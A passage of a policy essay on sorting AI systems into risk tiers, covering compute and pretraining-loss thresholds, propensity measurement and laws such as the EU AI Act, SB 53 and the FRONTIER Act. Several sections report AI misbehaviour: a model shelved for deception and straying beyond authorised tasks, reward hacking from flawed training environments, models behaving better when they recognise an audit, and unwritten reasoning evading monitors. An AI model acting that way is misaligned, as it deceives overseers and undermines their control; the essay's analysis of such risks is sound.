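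These results come from small models that handled only text, were not trained as assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. The experiment doesn't show whether a frontier model could work out the missing facts from the science left in its training data. It is also unclear how much useful knowledge the models lost. The filters removed a lot of ordinary biology along with the dangerous kind, and a vaccine researcher might notice gaps that general benchmarks don't detect.

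### How open weights change a model's class

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can filter requests and answers, suspend users and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall them all. Anyone who downloads the model can delete the filters, train away its refusals and connect it to whatever tools they like. A cautious chat assistant can become an agent that carries out harmful requests soon after its release. Publication changes the model's means less than its inclination and opportunity, which now depend on the downloader.

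The same weights can therefore belong in one class while the developer hosts them and in a higher class after publication. For a hosted model, it makes sense to judge the system as people use it. For an open model, the fair standard is the most dangerous version that somebody could make at reasonable cost, as in Aguirre's test for autonomy. To apply that standard, evaluators would have to retrain the model for harmful purposes before its release, which the Singapore group noted is still uncommon. Theft has the same effect as publication, except that fewer people get a copy.

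Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can prevent misuse. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones in capability by six to twelve months, which is longer than Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate. An attacker who can't get past the filters of a hosted model can wait for an equally capable open one. Releasing weights can still be the right choice, since it lets outsiders study models and helps keep a few companies from controlling AI. But a developer can't reverse the decision after release.

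### Which limits last

How long a limit lasts depends on who is testing it.

| Limit | Against accidents and ordinary users | Against someone who has the weights | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or human approval | Good, until the owner loosens it | None | Slow work, or no work on live systems |
| Unlearning after training | Fair | Weak | Some legitimate uses in the suppressed field |
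| Filtered training data | Good, unless the model can look the information up | Moderate, and untested on frontier models | Poorer help in the filtered field |
| A weaker model | Good, until the owner upgrades | Good, until a stronger open model appears | Hard tasks are out of reach |

Limits on autonomy are the easiest to impose and remove. Whoever runs the system can lift them, and often profits from doing so. They are still worth having, because most owners aren't attackers and a firm that is liable for its agent's mistakes has a reason to leave them in place. But these limits shouldn't be the only reason for putting a powerful model in a low tier.

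Limits on a model survive a change of owner only when the model never learned the dangerous material or isn't capable enough to use it. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is better than limiting overall capability when the danger depends on a narrow body of knowledge, as with some biological weapons, because the model stays useful for nearly everything else. Filtering works poorly for hacking because the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it, and a filter strict enough to remove the former would damage the latter. For hacking, the choice is closer to the one the intelligence view describes, between a less capable model and strict control over who can run it.

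## Measuring the properties that matter

A strict rule for dangerous models is only as good as the test that decides which models it covers. Training compute is the easiest property of a model to measure. How well the model predicts text takes a little more work to measure, and what it can do takes hundreds of tests. Its propensities are the hardest to measure, but they matter most if the danger comes from goals.

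### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. A developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For example, a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so 25,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under four months.

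Among models built in the same way, those trained with more compute usually perform better, so compute is a reasonable proxy for ability. Regulators can also apply a compute rule before a model exists, without agreeing on which abilities to test. A very large training run is also hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models.

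Compute becomes a worse proxy for ability as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less of it. If the compute required fell by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a threshold still set at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had by itself left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

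The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But the count includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't reach the low figure by leaving out either stage. Outsiders had generally guessed too high because laboratories keep these numbers secret. Compute is therefore easy to measure only for someone with access to a developer's records.

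A threshold for a single training run also doesn't count the compute that developers spend on research. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and generate training data. A limit on a company's total compute would therefore slow progress more reliably than a limit on the compute used to train each model, although it wouldn't show which of the company's models are dangerous.

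### What pretraining loss measures

Before a developer trains a model to hold a conversation or solve problems, it trains a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss is the base model's average error on text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

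$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position i. Suppose a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The two errors are 0.69 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

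In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. He gives the loss as log-perplexity, which can be converted to perplexity.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
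| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced new mathematics, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%. Much of any text consists of easy tokens that even a weak model gets right, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a familiar name, so the remaining improvement has to come from harder ones. To predict the next line of a program, for instance, a model may have to work out what a function defined hundreds of lines earlier will return.

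Pachocki argues that most other methods in AI harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a good predictor makes it possible to encode likely tokens in very few bits. He thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress on this task, so researchers could use the prediction loss to anticipate an ability before anyone has written a test for it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, had already proposed studying new abilities in terms of loss instead of model size or compute.

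A model's loss is the closest developers have come to a practical measure for the view that risk depends on intelligence alone. Like Legg and Hutter's score, it sums up general competence in one number but doesn't measure which goals that competence will serve.

Pachocki would use the measure to set "common limits". Developers would agree on a level of loss, together with other measurements, and promise not to go beyond it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit. He doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and expects models in that range to be harder to audit.

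### How fast the loss is falling

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take about seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

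By November, the internal model had reached 0.732. If the loss kept falling at the recent rate, OpenAI would enter Pachocki's range in about two and a half months and leave it about seven weeks later. Straight lines through a few recent models are a poor basis for a forecast, but they suggest that developers would have to agree on a first limit within months to have it in place before those abilities arrive.

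The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this explains the bend but notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which could distort the earlier part of the curve.

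Anthropic's figures make a measurement error less likely, because its loss also fell faster in 2026 on different test data from OpenAI's, though the change was smaller. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post by 机器之心, states that the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 in the two years to February 2025, and from 0.250 to 0.225 in seven months of 2026.

### Why losses from different laboratories don't compare

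Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. These losses don't show which model predicts text better, because the two companies used different texts and different units.

The units differ because developers split text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 120. If one developer splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, the models' losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. The difference in token counts alone produces a gap as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

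*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a single limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to that limit. OpenAI's researchers replied that they hadn't proposed a specific formula and that the difference was easy to correct. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would correct it.

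Choosing the text is harder. Code is more predictable than news, and a model that saw the test during training will get a misleadingly low loss. A common limit would need fresh text that no developer had trained on, and somebody trustworthy to test the models companies keep secret. Until both are available, it's safer to compare only the shapes of the two curves, as Kaplan does.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

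Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, partly because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning. To show this, he compares the loss with a capability index, which summarizes a finished model's results on many tests.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* traces it to item response theory, a method that psychologists use to score tests. In a common version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

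$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. If a is 0.1, a model succeeds half the time at tasks of its own level, 73% of the time at tasks ten points easier and 27% of the time at tasks ten points harder. Because ability and difficulty share one scale, two models don't need to take the same tests. Evaluators can add harder tests when the strongest models start to solve all the old ones.

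Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, mostly from private tests. Kaplan compared these scores, among others, with the developers' own losses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

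GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that the loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's private tests, and the page *Epoch AI* notes that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order, with scores of about 128 to 130 for versions of GPT-4o, 137 for GPT-4.5, 142 for o1 and 147 for o3. Epoch also found that the best public score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's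 models hardly changed over those years. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. METR found that the capability index had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss, so neither can be converted into the other at a fixed rate.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models would still improve if their loss were capped. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured their base models' loss in a way that doesn't depend on tokens, and predicted their scores on Epoch's index from the loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. A cap would therefore slow progress to about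 52% of its uncapped rate, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Models would take about three years instead of one and a half to improve by 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Ivanov got similar results with web text and with code, which makes it less likely that the choice of code distorted the measure.

He isn't sure the result applies to closed frontier models. His estimate also comes from a period without a cap. If developers couldn't improve their base models, they would probably put more people and chips into the later stages, so a cap might slow them by less than half.

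### What developers would do under a limit

A developer near a limit on loss could raise a model's loss without making the model less useful. One crude way is to mix each of the model's predictions with 10% random guessing. The loss would rise by about 0.1, for example from 0.69 to 0.79, but the model's most likely next token would stay the same. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability. This model could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any test containing a Z, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

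An auditor would notice tricks like these. Kaplan worries more about choices that have innocent explanations, such as changing how a model's learning rate declines at the end of training, or training it partly on an objective other than prediction. These could raise the loss but leave the finished model just as good. Customers never see the loss, so a developer would lose nothing by making it worse. But to lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most measures, though easy to make worse deliberately.

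Kaplan's most important objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers the riskier kind of training. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with a reward), and a mistake in just one environment's reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

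As further evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. An automated audit scored their misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67. Stronger base models may generalise better from alignment training. But there are only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

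There is also evidence for the opposite risk. OpenAI found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and people can't monitor unwritten reasoning. Kaplan accepts this, but expects that better base models will also make better monitors. He and Pachocki disagree partly about what makes a model dangerous. Pachocki's limit is based on growing general ability as the main warning sign, in line with the intelligence view. Kaplan's objection is based on the idea, shared with the goals-and-autonomy view, that two equally capable models can differ in danger because of their training.

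Neither has shown that his preferred stage of training is the safer one to expand. Kaplan's case against relying on loss alone is still convincing, because models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. For the last, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the numbers.

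### A scale for propensities

A capability index can't show whether a model is inclined to misuse its abilities. Researchers usually measure an inclination by putting a model in many situations and counting how often it behaves in a certain way. The count depends heavily on the situations. If a model takes 30% of the gambles in a test, it may be reckless, or the gambles may have been good ones.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, address this by adapting the formula for ability. More ability never makes a model worse at a task, but both too much and too little of a propensity can. In one of their examples, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so success requires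 a moderate attitude to risk. They describe each task by the band of propensities that allow success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a(\theta-l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(ar)^2}$$

Now θ is the strength of the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the band, and r is half the band's width. The steepness a is greater for narrow bands. The denominator makes success certain in the middle of the band. For a band from −2 to 2 with a steepness of 1.65, a model with θ = 0 always succeeds, one with θ = 2 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one with θ = 3 succeeds 17% of the time. If the band has no upper end, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

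The width of the band accounts for how tempting a task is. For example, a model that likes red might have to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight liking for red makes the model fail, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking does. The formula can recover the strength of the preference from many such results.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities:

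- preferring red or blue
- avoiding or seeking risk
- extraversion or introversion
- ultracrepidarianism (giving answers about things one doesn't know) or prudence

The researchers wrote a scale from −3 to +3 for each inclination, and GPT-4.1 used it to estimate the band for every question. They kept the questions easy so that failures would reflect a model's inclination rather than a lack of skill. They then pushed models from six families towards one end or the other of each scale.

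The method detected how far the models had moved, and propensities estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate. Measurements of propensity and capability together predicted success better than either alone. These results support treating inclination as a separate quantity, as the model of means, inclination and opportunity does, and show that evaluators can sometimes measure it.

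These four propensities differ greatly from the ones that worry people most. A liking for red is harmless, and the researchers knew which way they had pushed each model. Nobody knows in advance whether a new frontier model is inclined to deceive its operators, and the model might have a reason to hide it. For deception, the band that leads to success is also the wrong target, since some tasks are easier for a dishonest model. Evaluators would have to use the formula to estimate how strong the propensity is, then decide separately how much of it to tolerate.

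### A release decided by behaviour

Developers already make decisions based on less exact measurements of behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

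A capability threshold had delayed the first Astra's release until OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. This time the problem was what the model tended to do. A limit on compute or loss couldn't have caught it, because such a limit applies equally to deceptive and honest models of the same ability.

OpenAI could make this decision without an absolute scale for deception because it could compare the model with earlier ones. It was also acting on a bad result, which is easier to trust than a good one. If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is less reliable evidence of how it will behave in use. A model has much less reason to pretend to be deceptive, so failing an alignment test is a sound reason to hold it back, while passing is a weaker reason to put it in a lower risk tier.

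## How laws and proposed rules sort AI systems

OpenAI could judge GPT-6.1 Astra by comparing it with earlier models, but a regulator first has to decide which of many thousands of AI systems should face demanding tests. Laws use a trigger for this, a property that officials can check fairly easily and that stands in for something harder to check. Similarly, police measure a car's speed because no instrument measures recklessness. Two laws written to address the same danger can cover different systems because their triggers differ.

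### The EU's tiers by use

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts most systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. A system can fall into the next class, high-risk, either because its use is on a list that includes screening job applicants, grading students and managing critical infrastructure, or because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift or a medical device. For most chatbots, the only duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and the Act adds no duties for most other software.

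A system's use serves as a proxy for the harm that a mistake could do to someone's safety or rights. A crude program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a far more intelligent one that recommends films is not. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, and make sure people can oversee and overrule the system.

Most of these duties have not started. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, had postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans apps that make fake nude images of people.

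### General-purpose models in the EU

A language model has no single use, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A large model that can do only one kind of job, such as forecasting the weather, doesn't count. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

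General-purpose models with "systemic risk" face stricter rules. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) still gave this figure in September, after the Digital Omnibus. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, for example when better algorithms make it outdated. As Aguirre points out, compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so the threshold can miss a dangerous model if either proxy fails.

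The Commission can also put a model that is below the threshold into the stricter class, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data and training compute, and the kinds of input and output it handles, such as biological sequences. They also include its performance on tests, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. The criteria therefore cover capability, generality, autonomy and access, but not what a model is inclined to do.

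A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. Suppose a company used 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a model that turned out much weaker than the leading ones. It could submit test results to show this, but the model would stay in the stricter class unless the company convinced the Commission. If the Commission itself designated the model, the developer can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new reasons.

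Developers of models in this class must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Aguirre criticises the Act for exempting military AI and for weak enforcement against American companies. He also objects that it doesn't stop anyone from building a superintelligent system, because it only restricts what developers bring to the EU. This last objection matters most to people who think a sufficiently capable system is dangerous even before its release.

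### Three sources of risk in the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security divides the sources of systemic risk almost as the model of means, inclination and opportunity does.

| Source of risk | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Help with weapons, hacking, long-term planning, evading human oversight, automating AI research |
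| Propensities | Misalignment with human intentions, disregard for the law, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other circumstances | Access to tools and infrastructure, weak human oversight, release strategy, vulnerability to theft, number of users |

Signatories have to consider all three when they assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

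The Code treats capabilities and propensities less equally when a developer divides risk into tiers. The developer must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. This is understandable because evaluators can measure capabilities far better, but it means that two models with the same capabilities can share a tier even if one is much more likely to deceive its operators.

### California and New York

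California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets thresholds for training compute and developer revenue. A general model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The fullest duties apply only if its developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Compute is a proxy for the model's capability, and revenue is mainly a proxy for the developer's ability to pay for compliance.

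Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. The law makes some of the companies' voluntary promises binding, although the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

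SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. These correspond closely to concerns about capabilities, autonomy and loss of control. But a model that could contribute in all three ways still falls outside the law if it was trained with too little compute, as most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were.

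The law considers a model's propensities mainly after they have caused problems, so a deceptive model faces no stricter rules before release than an honest one of the same size. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

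Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53, and the two laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further than both states, with regular reports on a developer's overall risk and at least one independent evaluator.

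### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill of 2026, sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. Representatives from both parties introduced it in the House on 23 July. According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

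Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill whose duties for developers include model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk management plans, incident reports and outside audits. Under the bill's text, which Lori Trahan's office published, very large developers would also need a government-licensed private organisation to assess whether their policies and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's but adds help with cyber weapons.

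Money is easier to audit than capability, and finding a better algorithm doesn't lower a developer's spending unless its research also becomes cheaper. But a start-up that spends $3 billion on AI and earns $40 million would fall outside the "large" tier, even if its model were as capable as those of companies a hundred times richer. So would a group that steals a frontier model. The bill therefore works best if the most dangerous systems keep coming from the few richest companies.

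The FRONTIER Act would also replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but Saxena reported on 17 September that none had reached a vote of the full House (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

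### Amodei's outline and its critics

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed what such legislation should contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so he would regulate development as well as products. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and other reports describe five elements:

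- Developers would assess the risks of every new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
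- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- The government would regulate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei had considered limiting the compute that companies use for research. Amodei now prefers that an agency stop models that reach a capability threshold before their developers have matching safeguards. Capability thresholds reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit only slows it down. But thresholds depend on the agency having good tests, which a compute limit doesn't require.

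The waiting period addresses how fast AI improves AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. During that time, evaluators could look for problems in the new model before it helped develop its successors. The developer could still use its older models for research, so the rule would slow progress only to the extent that the new model was better at research.

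Parekh thinks the power to block training, combined with capability thresholds, would be close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Even so, the agency would often have to decide before the model existed, using the results of smaller models and the developer's plans.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls the outline "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the big companies it is supposed to restrain, because start-ups can't absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators as those companies can. He adds that such rules make no sense for the many small models that businesses adapt to their own needs. VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

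The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which models a rule covers. A rule for frontier models would not apply to a shop's customised chatbot, so the cost would fall on start-ups that want to build frontier models. That is a real barrier to competition, but having less money does not make a start-up's model safer. The advocates' reply supports rules for some small models, but it gives little reason to put every small model through the same audits as a frontier model.

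Dave Karpf, who regularly analyses the writings of technology executives, raised a different objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei partly meets this objection in his second essay, where he argues that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, but his company still has an interest in how Congress writes the law.

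*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, an agency that approved models that met those standards would approve models that nobody should build.

He does agree with Amodei that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors and the Senate negotiators don't share this view. He and Amodei also agree that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care.

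*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of some federal law. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes.

### Aguirre's five tiers

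Aguirre proposes sorting AI systems by how many of three properties are strong in them: autonomy, generality and intelligence. The proposal also includes a limit on compute.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None of the three is strong | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One is strong | Nothing | A safety case, if the use and risk call for it |
| RT-2 | Two are strong | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
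| RT-3 | All three are strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and shows that people can control the system and shut it down |
| RT-4 | Training above 10²⁷ operations, or operation above 10²⁰ a second | Banned until an international agreement lifts the limit | Banned on the same terms |

The count stands for the chance that a system could replace people and escape their control. The compute limits are a backstop in case a developer or regulator misjudges the other properties. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the limit on operation corresponds to roughly 100,000 chips. That limit would restrict how fast a system could think and act and how capable it could become.

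Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than the state laws do. If a developer uses a large model to teach a small one, the small model's total includes the compute used to train both. For example, if the large model took 9 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the small one took another 2 × 10²⁶, the small model's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁷, just over the limit. This makes it harder to get a powerful model under the limit by splitting its training between two models.

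Since new regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Under American law, an accident victim who sues a company usually has to show that it was careless. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems in which autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high: the developer would pay for the harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this standard to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from any company responsible and leave the companies to divide the cost. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal charges.

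A developer could return to ordinary liability through a safe harbour. It would have to show an approved auditor or agency one of the following about its system:

- it is weak, meaning roughly below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks
- it is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks
- it is passive, so that even modest changes would not let it do much without people
- it is provably safe, or its expected harm is negligible

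A further safe harbour would cover systems that use little compute, and the developer would need to provide only a credible estimate of that compute. The threshold would be at most a tenth of the limits in the table, which for training means at most 10²⁶ operations. This probably looked cautious when Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025, but by late 2026 developers were training some frontier models with less. The safe harbour could therefore now exempt systems that strict liability was meant to cover, if running them also took little enough compute.

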